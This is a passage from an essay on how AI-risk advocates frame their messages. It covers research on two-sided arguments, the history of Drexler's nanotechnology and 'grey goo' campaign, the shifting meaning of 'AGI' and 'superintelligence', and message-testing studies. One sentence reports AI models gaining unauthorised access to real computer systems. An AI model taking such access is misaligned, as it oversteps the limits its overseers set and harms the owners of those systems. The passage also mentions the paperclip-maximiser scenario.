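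*Persuasive Success And Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct* describes a 1999 meta-analysis by the communication researcher Daniel O'Keefe. Across 42 studies, refutational two-sided messages were more persuasive than one-sided ones, with an average correlation of 0.08. Across 65 studies, nonrefutational two-sided messages were less persuasive than one-sided ones, with an average correlation of −0.05. An earlier review, *Meta‐analysis comparing the persuasiveness of one‐sided and two‐sided messages*, had found the same order of persuasiveness. Allen, Hale and colleagues (1990) had also found it using 17 different messages in *Testing a model of message sidedness*.

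These effects are small. If half of all listeners ended up agreeing with the speaker, a correlation of 0.08 would mean that 54 in 100 agreed after hearing the refutational message, compared with 46 in 100 after the one-sided message. When the message raised an objection without answering it, about 47 or 48 in 100 would agree, compared with 52 or 53 after the one-sided message.

When O'Keefe and Hoeken pooled all 107 studies without separating the two kinds of two-sided message, the average difference was almost exactly zero because the two kinds have opposite effects that nearly cancel. A rough weighted average, (42 × 0.08 − 65 × 0.05) ÷ 107, is about 0.001. An advocate who knows only that two-sided messages make no difference on average can't tell which kind to use.

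O'Keefe and Hoeken also calculated where the result of a new, similar study would probably fall. For two-sided messages the range was −0.28 to 0.27, so a particular message could do much better or much worse than the average. Focusing on particular kinds of message or audience seldom made the outcome more predictable, since 90 of the 93 ranges for these narrower groups included both gains and losses. Messages can still persuade people, because two versions can both work very well even if the difference between them is very small.

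Answering an objection may help by signalling that the speaker has considered other views, according to *How corrective messages persuade in AI era*, a study of health misinformation. The paper cites research in which two-sided corrections worked especially well on people who firmly believed the misinformation. An advocate of a ban on superintelligence should probably mention the medicines that a ban might delay and explain why the ban is still worth it. An advocate who has no good answer faces a harder choice, because admitting the drawback may lose a few listeners in every hundred.

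### When counterarguments reversed the shift

Grace and Young (2024), in *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, tested arguments about AI on about 570 members of the American public in four survey rounds, the largest with 500 people. Participants first estimated how likely very advanced AI was to cause human extinction or leave humanity substantially disempowered. Each then read one of eleven short arguments, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and made a second estimate.

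At first, Grace and Young listed counterarguments under each argument. Of the 40 people who saw them, 21 lowered their estimate of the danger, 7 raised it and 12 kept it the same. Many of those who lowered it had called the argument fairly compelling. Without the counterarguments, the average estimate rose. In the largest round, 20% of people raised their estimate and 15% lowered it, for an average rise of about 1.3 percentage points.

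The counterarguments had no replies. For example, in *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, Grace and Young described the worry that AI may help some people impose a future that most others would hate. They then noted that human values might be fairly similar, and that the same worry applies to anything that gives people power. Readers therefore saw a nonrefutational message, the kind O'Keefe found least persuasive. A commenter suggested following each counterargument with a response, which would be a good test of whether refuting the counterarguments undoes their effect on readers.

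The reversal is unlikely to be due to chance alone. If people were equally likely to move up or down, a split as uneven as 21 to 7 would occur about once in 80 tries. But 40 people is a small group, and Grace and Young removed the counterarguments between rounds instead of randomly assigning who would see them, so anything else that changed between rounds could have contributed. They called the survey "small and scrappy" and did not check it carefully for errors.

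Other results make the estimates look unreliable. One of the eleven "arguments" was a dummy, consisting only of the claim that AI might contribute a great deal to making music, yet participants rated it the third most compelling. People also gave lower estimates when they chose from buttons than when they typed a number or moved a slider. One person rated an argument 4 out of 5 for compellingness, then cut their estimate from 26% to 0%. An average rise of 1.3 points could easily be noise in data like these.

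The argument from expert opinion did worst at raising estimates, which is a problem for campaigners who rely on it, as the invented danger-first appeal does. But this may be due to its wording, which gave 5% as an example of the chance that experts put on extinction. Participants' own estimates averaged 24%, with a median of 11%, so many people may have moved towards the experts' lower number, as the same commenter pointed out.

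### Whether a warning is an advertisement

Some critics think that extinction warnings serve the companies that make AI. Kayser-Bril (2026) made this argument in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, written for AlgorithmWatch, a group that scrutinises automated decision-making. Tobacco companies fought regulation by asking for more research into harms that people were already suffering. Kayser-Bril argued that AI executives instead talk about harms that may come later, which makes discrimination and deepfakes look minor and suggests that only the people who built such dangerous systems can manage them.

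Kayser-Bril's main evidence is a sequence of events. In March 2023, while the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, Elon Musk and other executives signed a letter calling for a pause on new models, but none of them paused. By September the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, was repeating the extinction warning and praising the industry's voluntary rules. Later she pushed to weaken the Act. Kayser-Bril supposed that executives had noticed how well the story worked, and thought a secret plan unlikely.

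The sequence has other explanations. The Future of Life Institute, which sells no AI, published the letter. Politicians had also just seen ChatGPT, which would have changed their ideas about AI regardless of what executives said. Kayser-Bril wrote in April that the warnings owed more to *The Terminator* than to facts. That claim is less convincing since July 30, when Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, reported three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, though these incidents don't show that AI will kill everyone.

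Serazio's version of the charge is harder to answer because it doesn't depend on anybody's motives. A sincere warning can still work as advertising, because customers may infer that a technology powerful enough to end civilisation can easily handle routine tasks such as email. He applied this to Jacob Coxon, who insisted when he resigned from Anthropic that the fear was "not a marketing stunt". Serazio accepted that the risks could be real, but thought such warnings still helped to justify the enormous sums that investors had put into AI.

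Anthropic's advertising shows why people are suspicious. The company announced the campaign in *Inviting hard questions* (2026), saying it wanted to understand the public's hopes and concerns and promising to report what it did about them. In *New Anthropic Ad Implies AI Could Kill Us All*, Landymore (2026) reports that the commercial opens with a burning house. A voice asks who will hit the brakes if we need to, and the film cuts to a cemetery with hundreds of headstones. Fast Company Middle East's *Advertising isn’t the answer to Anthropic’s hard questions* recounts that the questions become hopeful about halfway through, and someone asks whether AI could help her be a better teacher and mother. The commercial ran during a World Cup quarter-final. Viewers mocked it, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that he had thought it was satire.

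This message combined promise and danger, as CRN's did, but CRN's two unpaid volunteers were not selling nanofactories. Jeff Beer, who wrote the Fast Company article, thought AI companies had no good choice of tone, because fun advertisements trivialise serious issues and people call grave ones insincere.

Many people who warn about AI are in CRN's position. MIRI and ControlAI want governments to forbid the product they warn about, so their warnings are unlikely to be marketing. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 partly so that he could speak freely. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI, he was ready to give up about $2 million rather than sign an agreement that restricted what he could say. Campaigners depend on donations, and frightened donors may give more, but that gives campaigners no reason to want more people to buy AI.

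These cases are good evidence against the charge of bad faith, but they don't refute Serazio's argument, since an investor can hear a sincere warning from Hinton and conclude that AI must be worth buying. To measure how often this happens, someone would have to show the warning to some potential customers and not to others, then compare what they bought. Until then, campaigners can at least avoid describing only how powerful AI is. The danger-first appeal in the table would work fairly well as an advertisement if it left out the words "that nobody knows how to control".

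## Keeping control of a message once it is public

However carefully advocates balance a message, other people will shorten it, dramatise it and borrow its words. The best-documented example is Drexler's campaign for molecular manufacturing. After he made the word "nanotechnology" famous, scientists gave it another meaning, and a novelist turned Drexler's warning about grey goo into a thriller. When the United States government began spending billions of dollars on nanotechnology, hardly any of the money went to the technology he had proposed.

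### How "nanotechnology" changed its meaning

The Japanese researcher Norio Taniguchi coined the word "nanotechnology" in 1974 to describe very precise machining, according to *Moses of the Nanoworld* (1999), MIT Technology Review's profile of Drexler. Drexler gave the word a new meaning in 1986, and others soon competed with him to define it.

*Rage against Self-replicating Machines* (Granqvist and Laurila, 2011) traces what happened over the next two decades. It draws on interviews with 16 scientists, officials, lobbyists and futurists, and on 52 Foresight newsletters, 262 news items from *Science*, 327 newspaper stories and the transcripts of 12 congressional hearings. The study found that a rival meaning of "nanotechnology" appeared only a year after *Engines of Creation*, when Britain's National Physical Laboratory offered money for nanotechnology and defined it by size alone.

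| Year | Who used the word | What they meant by it |
|---|---|---|
| 1974 | Norio Taniguchi | Machining to within a micrometre or less |
| 1986 | Drexler | Molecular machines that build things atom by atom, including copies of themselves |
| 1987 | National Physical Laboratory | Making and measuring things between 0.1 and 100 nanometres in size |
| From 2000 | The US government's programme | Understanding and controlling matter between about 1 and 100 nanometres |

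By 1990 Foresight was complaining in its newsletter about the "broader, British meaning" of "nanotechnology". But scientists liked the word because it suggested the next step after microtechnology and did not commit them to any claims about self-copying machines. They founded the journal *Nanotechnology* in 1990. Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University, read *Engines of Creation* in 1991 and later said it had started him in the field. He set up a nanotechnology programme at Rice the next year, and in 1996 he shared a Nobel Prize for discovering fullerenes, carbon molecules shaped like footballs.

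Foresight welcomed these scientists to its conferences, where Smalley spoke in 1995 and 1997. About 300 people registered for the 1998 meeting, including more than 120 from universities and government laboratories. Drexler told the audience, which listened politely, that there was no controversy about his ideas because only one side had a case. Smalley told MIT Technology Review that Drexler was "now almost a bystander".

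Christine Peterson predicted this in March 1998, when she wrote in Foresight's newsletter that "wannabes looking for funding" always pick up attractive terms, and that Foresight would probably have to "keep migrating" to new ones. The newsletter later encouraged members to try other terms with researchers and policymakers and report how it went. Drexler increasingly used "molecular manufacturing" for his original idea.

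### How the idea attracted money for something else

Scientists had a practical reason to promote nanotechnology. A science lobbyist told Granqvist and Laurila that Congress was doubling the budget for biomedical research over five years, while funding for physics, chemistry and engineering stagnated. A national nanotechnology programme could get politicians excited about those fields again. President Bill Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative in January 2000. In his speech he recalled that the physicist Richard Feynman had asked, in a 1959 lecture, what would happen if people could arrange atoms one by one. Drexler had revived that largely forgotten lecture to support his own ideas. Between 2000 and 2005, public funding for nanotechnology increased about tenfold in both the United States and the European Union.

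The programme's supporters made promises almost as large as Drexler's. *Narratives for Nanotech* (Toumey 2005) describes a colourful government booklet that looked forward to invisible aircraft and industry without smoke, but the programme's planners distanced themselves from Drexler's assemblers. Schummer, in *Societal and Ethical Implications of Nanotechnology*, observed that researchers in almost every field were relabelling their best work "nano". Chemists who rejected Drexler's machines still referred to his visions when promoting their own projects. In a 1995 speech about storing energy in carbon nanotubes, Smalley compared the possible uses of nanotechnology to the "Christmas Wish List of our civilization".

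The new meaning of "nanotechnology" was so broad that the programme could hardly fail. One physicist said that asking about its prospects was like asking whether chemistry would produce any breakthroughs in the next ten years. The broad meaning made the word very useful for raising money, but listeners could no longer tell whether a speaker meant a nanofactory or stain-resistant trousers.

### How grey goo reached a mass audience

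Three months after Clinton's announcement, Bill Joy warned readers of *Wired* in *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000) that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology were "threatening to make humans an endangered species". Joy had co-founded the computer company Sun Microsystems and spoken at Foresight events, so he was hard to dismiss as an enemy of technology. He repeated Drexler's warning about grey goo, but he wanted scientists to give up the research, which Drexler had never proposed.

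Michael Crichton then used the idea in his novel *Prey* (2002), in which a swarm of nanomachines escapes from a laboratory. The first printing was 1.58 million copies, and a related story ran in *Parade*, a newspaper supplement with a circulation of 36 million. In January 2003 the ETC Group, a Canadian organisation that monitors new technologies, referred to the futurists' concerns in a report. Prince Charles was among those who publicly expressed alarm about grey goo.

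Scientists working on nanotubes and coatings had benefited from the excitement about nanotechnology, but they remembered how quickly Europeans had turned against genetically modified food. At first they ignored Bill Joy's warnings about nanotechnology, but by November 2000 the Stanford biophysicist Steven Block told *Science* that researchers needed "to divorce" themselves from "the lunatic fringe".

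The scare briefly helped Foresight. In April 2003 a congressional committee invited Peterson and the futurist Ray Kurzweil to testify about the effects of nanotechnology on society, and long-term risks dominated the hearing. Vicki Colvin, a chemist, discussed the less dramatic question of whether nanoparticles harm people's health. But no futurists took part in the government programme's large workshop on these social effects that December.

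### Drexler against Smalley

In September 2001 Smalley argued in *Scientific American* that molecular assemblers were impossible. Drexler answered with open letters. The resulting exchange of four letters appeared in *Chemical & Engineering News*, and Baum (2003) introduced it in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*.

Smalley had pictured an assembler with tiny fingers that picked up single atoms. He thought the fingers would be too fat to fit where a reaction takes place, and too sticky to let go of the atoms. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. His machines would bring reactive molecules together in the right position, as enzymes do. Smalley pointed out that enzymes need water, and that nobody can make steel or silicon in water. Drexler then described a factory that used conveyors, with no enzymes, living cells or "swarms of roaming,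 replicating nanobots". Smalley compared this to pushing a boy and a girl together to make them fall in love, and said that pushing molecules together usually produces the wrong reaction.

Drexler and Smalley were discussing different machines, which is the most important thing about their exchange for outreach. Drexler was defending the factory he had described in *Nanosystems* in 1992, while Smalley was attacking the self-copying "nanobot" he had read about in *Engines of Creation*. *Nanosystems*, a long technical book, had been out for eleven years, yet even Smalley, a Nobel laureate who had spoken at Drexler's conferences, still had the older design in mind. The new design hadn't removed self-copying either, since Drexler said the factories could build more factories.

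Smalley ended by telling Drexler that "you and people around you have scared our children". He had recently spoken to about 700 pupils near Houston, hundreds of whom had written essays on "Why I Am a Nanogeek". Nearly half of the 30 best essays assumed that self-replicating nanobots were possible, and Smalley found most of the writers deeply worried about the future.

Thirty prize essays by young enthusiasts can't show how frightened children in general were, and Smalley didn't report where the writers got the idea. Crichton's bestselling novel from the year before is a likelier source than Drexler's 1986 book. But Crichton took his monster from Drexler's scenario, which Drexler could not withdraw once it was public.

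Drexler, in turn, accused Smalley of denying the danger to protect research funding, and warned that false reassurance would eventually cause a backlash against chemists. The New Atlantis, a journal about technology and society, argued that the two men had not addressed each other's points and that Smalley had abandoned scientific argument for an emotional appeal. It also pointed out that a frightening idea isn't necessarily false.

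### The missing study

Two days after the exchange appeared, President George W. Bush signed a law that expanded the nanotechnology programme. An earlier version of the bill had called for a study of whether molecular manufacturing was technically sound, with a timetable and a research agenda if possible. In the final version, Congress asked only whether "molecular self-assembly" was feasible. Manufacturers were already using self-assembly, in which molecules arrange themselves into a structure without a machine to place them.

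Drexler's supporters blamed the NanoBusiness Alliance, which represented companies in the field. Its president, Mark Modzelewski, ridiculed the accusation as a fantasy of "bloggers, Drexlerians, pseudo-pundits" and people living in their mothers' basements. But according to The New Atlantis, another alliance official had already told a reporter that the group had asked Senator John McCain's staff to remove the study.

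The journal argued that politicians believed they were funding Drexler's version. During the House debate, Representative Michael Burgess spoke of moving from miniaturisation "to an age of self-replication". But a few speeches can't show why Congress voted for the money, and the lobbyist's explanation about the neglect of physics and chemistry is at least as plausible.

It is also hard to tell how firmly the programme excluded Drexler. In an open letter to the president, he asked for the programme to make molecular machine systems "a central priority", and it did not. But he had joked at the 1998 conference that the government had never turned him down for a grant because he had never applied for one.

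### The attempt to retire grey goo

In June 2004 Drexler and Chris Phoenix published "Safe Exponential Manufacturing" in the journal *Nanotechnology*. They argued that factories without free-roaming, self-copying machines would be simpler and more efficient, so nobody would have a reason to do the difficult engineering that a runaway replicator required. They did not claim that grey goo was impossible, but they were more worried about deliberate misuse, especially new weapons.

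The publisher's press release announced that a pioneer had slain the "grey goo myths". Foresight titled its own version *Drexler Calms Fears of Runaway Replicators* (Foresight Institute, 2004). The BBC's *Nanotech guru turns back on 'goo'* (Rincon, 2004) reported that Drexler had "backed away from his famous claim". Readers of these headlines could easily have concluded that Drexler now thought nanotechnology was safe.

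Drexler complained that some of the coverage was incoherent. He cited the *Sydney Morning Herald*, which quoted him as finding "nothing to fear from nanotechnology" and, two sentences later, as warning of a far more serious danger from weapons. Journalists had described him as both a supporter and an opponent of nanotechnology, and this article presented him as both in one paragraph. The newspaper had garbled his position, but he was trying to calm one fear and raise another in the same announcement, and his own side's headlines mentioned only the first.

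The correction did not last. In April 2005 Lord Broers, president of Britain's Royal Academy of Engineering, again assured the public that robots running amok were "speculative and unproven", as BBC News reported in *Lecture sings praises of nanotech* (2005). In January 2008, three and a half years after the BBC ran its story about Drexler's change of mind, the website Nanowerk posted it as news under the title *Nanotechnology guru turns back on goo* (Nanowerk, 2008).

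Drexler regretted the name and the swarms. He suggested replacing the name with "deliberately engineered dangerous self-replication" and the swarms with a bulky desktop factory that had a fan and small rubber feet. The factory was a good idea. However, the long name would have attracted less attention, and he had wanted people to notice the risks. Somebody else might also have invented a catchier name.

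Foresight changed its emphasis too. In January 2004 Peterson told supporters to expect to hear more about the benefits, and both she and Drexler wanted to play down self-replication. In October 2005 the institute relaunched with a mission to ensure "the beneficial implementation of nanotechnology", and added near-term applications to its work. It had spent years trying to recover the original meaning of "nanotechnology" or find another word, but by then it had largely accepted the scientists' meaning.

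### Why Drexler lost control

Drexler argued in *Nanotechnology: From Feynman to Funding* (Drexler, 2004) that competition for money led specialists to change what they meant by "nanotechnology". In his account, they first broadened the term so that unrelated research could share the glamour of Feynman's vision. Once they had the money, they feared that public worry about that vision would endanger their funding, so they tried to narrow the term to exclude the kind of nanotechnology that had made it famous.

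The lobbying over the 2003 study supports the last part of this account. The first part fits less well, because the British laboratory had defined nanotechnology by size in 1987, long before scientists had a large programme to protect or a grey goo scare to escape. The physicist Richard Jones, in a comment published by The New Atlantis, called the story that scientists had hijacked the field "hugely misleading at almost every point". He thought Feynman's lecture was a loose set of ideas with no single vision to steal, and that Drexler was more original than the story implied. Jones also estimated that only a quarter to a third of the world's nanotechnology research was done in the United States. Researchers in China, Korea and Japan continued their work and took no interest in the American quarrel.

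Granqvist and Laurila put less weight on anyone's motives. In their view, futurists and novelists had made nanotechnology familiar and exciting, which helped scientists win political support. But the scientists could not control the popular meanings that came with the idea. They kept promising a revolution while dismissing Drexler's version as fantasy. They even used the term "self-replication" for ordinary chemical processes, so people outside the field could hardly tell the two sides apart. Kaplan and Radin (2011) likewise treated Drexler's debate with Smalley as part of a struggle over who could speak for nanotechnology.

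This is a better explanation than Drexler's of why the scare survived so many denials by eminent scientists. Jones, who was on the scientists' side, admitted that scientists had contributed to the confusion. In an essay reprinted in the post *Nanobots, nanomedicine, Kurzweil, Freitas and Merkle* on his blog, Soft Machines, he described how university press offices remove cautious language from research results. He also criticised the US National Cancer Institute for opening its nanotechnology plan with the goal of "eliminating suffering and death from cancer by 2015".

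Many scientists would give a simpler explanation, which is that Drexler's proposal was unsound and funders were right to leave it out. George Whitesides, a Harvard chemist, did not think the assembler was a workable strategy. Jones argued that engineers' intuitions fail at this scale, particularly inside the body, where molecules constantly jostle any machine and proteins stick to its surfaces. But he accepted that none of his objections proved the machines physically impossible. (Muehlhauser's explanation, that advocates sought publicity before they had done much technical work, would also account for some of the scientists' hostility.)

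### The 2006 review

The best independent judgement came from the study that Congress had ordered in a weakened form. In *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006), a chapter of the National Research Council's review of the American programme, the committee also considered more ambitious manufacturing, although it could have reported only that self-assembly worked.

The committee found that the technical arguments for molecular manufacturing used accepted science, but that many of the key ideas had not been demonstrated experimentally. It therefore could not reliably predict which reactions a molecular manufacturing system could carry out, or the system's speed, error rate or efficiency. It placed the work in a tradition of "visionary engineering analysis", alongside Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper on exploring space with rockets. It recommended funding experiments that could connect the theory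 to real physical systems.

This supported neither Smalley's claim that assemblers could never work nor Drexler's confidence that they would. Foresight announced the result as *National Academies nanotechnology report calls for experimentation toward molecular manufacturing*. The New Atlantis quoted Drexler's summary that the analysis rested on accepted knowledge and that research "deserves support". The summary was fair but omitted the committee's view that the arguments "do not yet constitute a research strategy".

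Around the fiftieth anniversary of Feynman's lecture, Adam Keiper reported in the same journal that the government had still not paid for even the exploratory experiments. Jones replied that the American programme had no doubt funded some work that used microscopes to move atoms and make them react. The two men were probably counting different things, since such work may be useful for molecular manufacturing without being part of any plan to achieve it.

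The committee's uncertainty is a good reason to reject any single explanation for Drexler's exclusion. A funder could reasonably have refused to pay for a nanofactory in 2003, because nobody could say how well it would work. But the same uncertainty was a reason to do the study, which the industry's lobbyists had tried to prevent.

### Why the corrections failed

Grey goo can be explained in one sentence, but Drexler's correction takes several, because a listener has to understand that runaway replicators are possible, that nobody needs them, and that something else is more dangerous. Anyone who repeats the correction will probably leave out at least one of these points. Every correction also had to mention grey goo, which introduced the term to people who had never heard of it.

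The public also heard two incompatible corrections. Smalley said self-copying nanobots could not exist, while Drexler said they could but there was no good reason to build them. A person who heard both might reasonably have concluded that experts disagreed about whether the world could end. Crichton, who was selling a novel, had no reason to correct anything.

The meaning of "nanotechnology" changed because the word had become valuable and nobody controlled its use. Scientists could qualify for new funding by adopting a broad definition, and politicians could announce a revolution without choosing between rival designs. "Molecular manufacturing" kept its meaning, but probably because no government was offering large sums for it. Adding an adjective would have been an easier way to avoid confusion. Physics World's *The future of nanotechnology* separates "incremental" and "evolutionary" nanotechnology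 from the "radical" kind that Drexler imagined.

Fight Aging! argued that sharing a word also made the quarrel worse. An advocate whose term becomes popular should therefore expect opposition from others who adopt it, especially if the advocate also uses it to describe a catastrophe.

### "AGI" and "superintelligence" by 2026

The term "AGI" has a history similar to that of "nanotechnology". The physicist Mark Gubrud used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in a paper for a Foresight conference on nanotechnology in 1997, but others popularised it several years later. Companies and politicians have since used "AGI" and "superintelligence" in ways that the terms' early users might not recognise.

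| Date | Who | How they used the term |
|---|---|---|
| April 2018 | OpenAI, in its charter | "AGI" for highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work |
| July 2025 | Mark Zuckerberg of Meta | "Personal superintelligence" for AI that helps individuals pursue their own goals |
| October 2025 | OpenAI and Microsoft | "AGI" as a contractual milestone, which an independent panel would have to verify |
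| November 2025 | Microsoft | "Humanist superintelligence" for advanced AI that stays within limits and serves people |
| September 2026 | Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia | "AGI" for something that had arrived, without naming a definition or test |
| By November 2026 | President Trump, according to the LessWrong critic of MIRI's film | "Super Intelligence" for ordinary AI |

Money again depends on what counts as AGI. Under the 2025 agreement, Microsoft would keep receiving a share of OpenAI's revenue until the panel confirmed that AGI existed. Some people have again switched to other terms. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wrote in 2024 that he preferred "powerful AI" because "AGI" was imprecise and had picked up too much baggage from science fiction.

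The AI terms have changed somewhat differently from "nanotechnology". Scientists separated "nanotechnology" from Drexler's machines because they did not want to build the machines or answer for them. AI companies do want to build general and superhuman systems, so they have no reason to call them impossible. Brockman and Huang may be using "AGI" much as people did before, since the term never had an agreed test. "Superintelligence" has changed more clearly. Yudkowsky used it to mean a mind that could remake the Solar System, whereas Zuckerberg used it for a helpful companion and Microsoft for a system that would by definition remain under control.

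AI advocates have also had trouble correcting a vivid scenario. Their closest equivalent to grey goo is the "paperclip maximiser", an imagined AI that turns the world into paperclips. Many people took it as a story about a factory owner who gives a careless order, but Yudkowsky had meant an AI that ends up with the goal of making some pointless molecular shape that nobody asked for. LessWrong's reference page now calls it a "squiggle maximizer", though the paperclip version remains much better known.

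The new uses of "superintelligence" are a problem for anyone who wants a ban. Senator Sanders and Representative Casar use the word in its older, more alarming sense in the title of their bill. A voter who knows the president's meaning might think they want to outlaw chatbots. ControlAI's definition, which is based on power, makes this mistake less likely, but only among people who read past the title.

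## Testing messages before using them

Advocates have little control over a message once other people start repeating it, so some groups now test their wording on a small audience first. In the two tests that compared many themes, people responded least to messages about extinction. Advocates disagree about what to conclude from this, partly because the tests differ so much in what they can prove.

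### How a message test works

Suppose a campaign for safety tests on powerful AI wants to know whether its leaflet about AI and children wins support. The campaign recruits about 3,000 people and randomly assigns each of them to read either the leaflet or an article of the same length about gardening. Everyone then says whether they support the tests. Because the assignment is random, the two groups should be alike in age, politics and everything else, apart from small chance differences. If 55% of the leaflet's readers support the tests and only 50% of the gardening readers do, the leaflet is the most likely reason for the gap.

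The gardening readers are the comparison group. Asking people for their opinion before and after they read is a poor substitute, because someone who has just read a warning about AI and is asked the same question again can guess which answer the researcher hopes for. Comparing two of the campaign's own leaflets shows which one works better, but both could still be putting people off.

The choice of outcome question also affects the results. "Did this leaflet make you more concerned?" encourages polite answers. "Do you support this law?" is better because the control group, who read about gardening, can answer it too. Offering people a real petition to sign is better still. Careful researchers preregister a test by publishing their questions and planned analysis before they collect any answers. Otherwise they could ask twenty questions and report only the one that came out well. They may also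 contact the same people a few weeks later to see how much of the difference between the groups remains.

### How many people it needs

A small test can easily pick the worse leaflet. If two leaflets have true success rates of 50% and 55%, and each is tested on only 100 people, the worse one will come out ahead in more than a fifth of tests.

Researchers usually choose a group size that meets two standards. If the leaflet does nothing, luck should produce a "significant" gap only 5% of the time. If it really raises support from 50% to 55%, the test should detect this 80% of the time, which researchers call 80% power. The number of people needed in each group is then roughly

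(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.55 × 0.45) ÷ 0.05²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% standard and the 0.84 from the 80% standard. The answer is 1,560, or about 1,570 with a slightly more exact method. The same method shows what smaller groups can detect.

| People in each group | Smallest rise from 50% that the test would detect 80% of the time |
|---|---|
| 25 | 36 points |
| 100 | 19 points |
| 300 | 11 points |
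| 750 | 7 points |
| 1,200 | 6 points |
| 1,570 | 5 points |
| 6,270 | 2.5 points |

Detecting an effect half as large requires four times as many people. The table is for studies that ask two separate groups a yes-or-no question, so it is only a rough guide for studies that use rating scales, and it doesn't apply to studies in which everyone sees every message.

### Before-and-after tests

In 2023 Alexia Georgiadis of the Existential Risk Observatory, which tries to make the public aware of such risks, surveyed 500 American and Dutch adults in ten batches of 50. Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century, read a news article or watched a video about the danger, and then estimated the chance again (Otto 2023, *Paper Summary*). The average estimate rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. Participants also ranked events that might end humanity, and about 40% moved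 AI up their list or added it.

Five hundred people are plenty for detecting a change of that size when each person answers twice. But there was no comparison group, and recruiting more people would not have fixed that. Georgiadis also counted any rise in a person's estimate as greater awareness and any fall as no effect, as one commenter pointed out. On that measure, people who changed their answers at random would look like a success. (The averages don't have this fault.)

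Videos did better than articles, but the study included only three videos, and one commenter thought the longer items had worked best. Readers also disagreed about why a CNN clip featuring Stephen Hawking had done so well, and a single clip was not enough to settle the question. One reader credited Hawking's reputation. Another replied that an article about Hawking had not stood out, and that most of the clip was an interview with the documentary maker James Barrat.

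Wilson, who had found his friends and family so hard to convince, ran a pilot study with 100 people, 20 of them friends and relatives. Each read one of four short texts, and 79% said afterwards that they had become more concerned about catastrophic risks from AI. He took this as confirmation that short texts can change people's minds. But he had asked people to rate their own change, and nobody had read an unrelated text. With 25 readers for each text he could have detected only enormous differences between them, and he found no significant ones. He recognised that the sample was too small for that purpose. (A 2026 survey of people at a Harvard event, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), also has no comparison group.)

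*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026), a study from New York University and Boston University, used both designs and shows the difference between them. The researchers randomly assigned 718 people to articles that described AI systems either in human terms, such as how they "think", or in plain technical ones. When they compared the groups, the wording had made little or no difference to people's views, although critics often complain that human terms mislead the public.

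Hou and colleagues also surveyed another 97 people before and after they read alarming articles about catastrophic risks. Afterward, these readers thought worse of AI's effect on society and had less faith in safety testing. The first result is more reliable because the question was the same both times. The questions about safety testing were different the second time, which may explain the gloomier answers. It was unclear whether the articles made people more worried about losing control of AI, which is the most important worry for a warning about extinction to create.

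### Focus groups, dial tests and rankings

In a focus group, a moderator discusses a message with a handful of people. In a dial test, people rate a message as they listen by turning a dial or moving a slider, so the researcher can see which sentences raised or lowered their ratings. Both methods can reveal a confusing phrase or an unexpected objection. Neither can show how many people a message would win over, because there is no comparison group that didn't hear it. In a focus group, one confident speaker can also sway the rest.

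A researcher can put a dial test inside a large survey, where no confident speaker can sway the others, and get a better idea of how common each reaction is. *UK Compass*, a British survey, did this with five messages about AI policy. The strongest messages named who was responsible, what choice they were making, what was at stake and what should be done. But a dial records how persuasive a sentence seems to the listener, and people aren't always good judges of what persuades them.

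The London School of Economics' *How climate movements can use social media* reports that people said gentle, polite messages would motivate them. But when the researchers tested different messages on 350,000 people, urgent ones that told them what to do worked better.

### Jobs, children and extinction

For *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues asked 1,063 Americans in October 2025 which messages they thought would make them most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. The researchers came from the Seismic Foundation, the agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. They tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each person saw four at a time, picked the most and least compelling, and repeated this 15 times with different sets.

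Messages about jobs did best on average. Messages about children also did very well, and their scores varied least between wordings. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had modest appeal. Those about inequality and mental health did worse, and those about extinction did worst.

Forcing people to choose stops them from rating everything highly. Each message also appeared about 3,500 times (1,063 people × 60 messages ÷ 18), so the ranking of these particular messages is fairly precise. But the ranking is only relative, so the top message might persuade hardly anyone and the bottom one might still persuade many people. Three messages are also a small sample for judging a theme. One odd message, about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real, pulled down the average for mental health.

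Trippenbach and colleagues attributed the result to people's tendency to push away thoughts of death, underestimate exponential growth and ignore dangers unlike anything in their own lives. They conceded that they had borrowed these ideas from other fields and had not tested them on AI. They also mentioned an awkward exception, *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war that did affect public opinion. They answered that viewers knew the pictures of Hiroshima, and many remembered bombed cities. If so, people can face the idea of mass death when they can picture it, and the obstacle for AI may be that they can't picture how it would cause such a disaster.

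A randomised British trial with a stronger design reached a similar result. Social Change Lab, which studies social movements, tested 11 arguments on 3,467 people and reported in ZNetwork's *The data center fight is going global* that environmental harm was the strongest predictor of willingness to act. Extinction again came last. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a 2026 LessWrong essay by a technology entrepreneur, gives some of the scores: 100 for the environment, 58 for jobs, 38 for harm to relationships and 14 for extinction. The top score of exactly 100 suggests that the scores are relative to the highest one, so the 14 probably doesn't mean that 14% of people were willing to act.

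If each participant read one argument, each argument had about 315 readers, enough to detect a gap of about 11 points. The trial could therefore distinguish the top arguments from the bottom ones more reliably than it could distinguish arguments with adjacent ranks. Eleven arguments make 55 pairs, and at the 5% significance level nearly three of those would appear to differ by chance alone, unless the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. Social Change Lab's *How to mobilize people on AI risk experimental message testing* lists the Climate Emergency Fund among recent funders. This is a possible source of bias because the environmental argument ranked first, although the trial was preregistered, which limits this risk.

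Messages about jobs did best in the American study but only moderately well in the British one. Differences between the studies may partly explain this, since the American test had no environmental theme and the questions were different. The focus groups that Trippenbach and colleagues describe suggest another reason. People worried about their jobs but saw retraining as their own responsibility, so they seldom thought of the problem as political.

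### The dispute over what to say first

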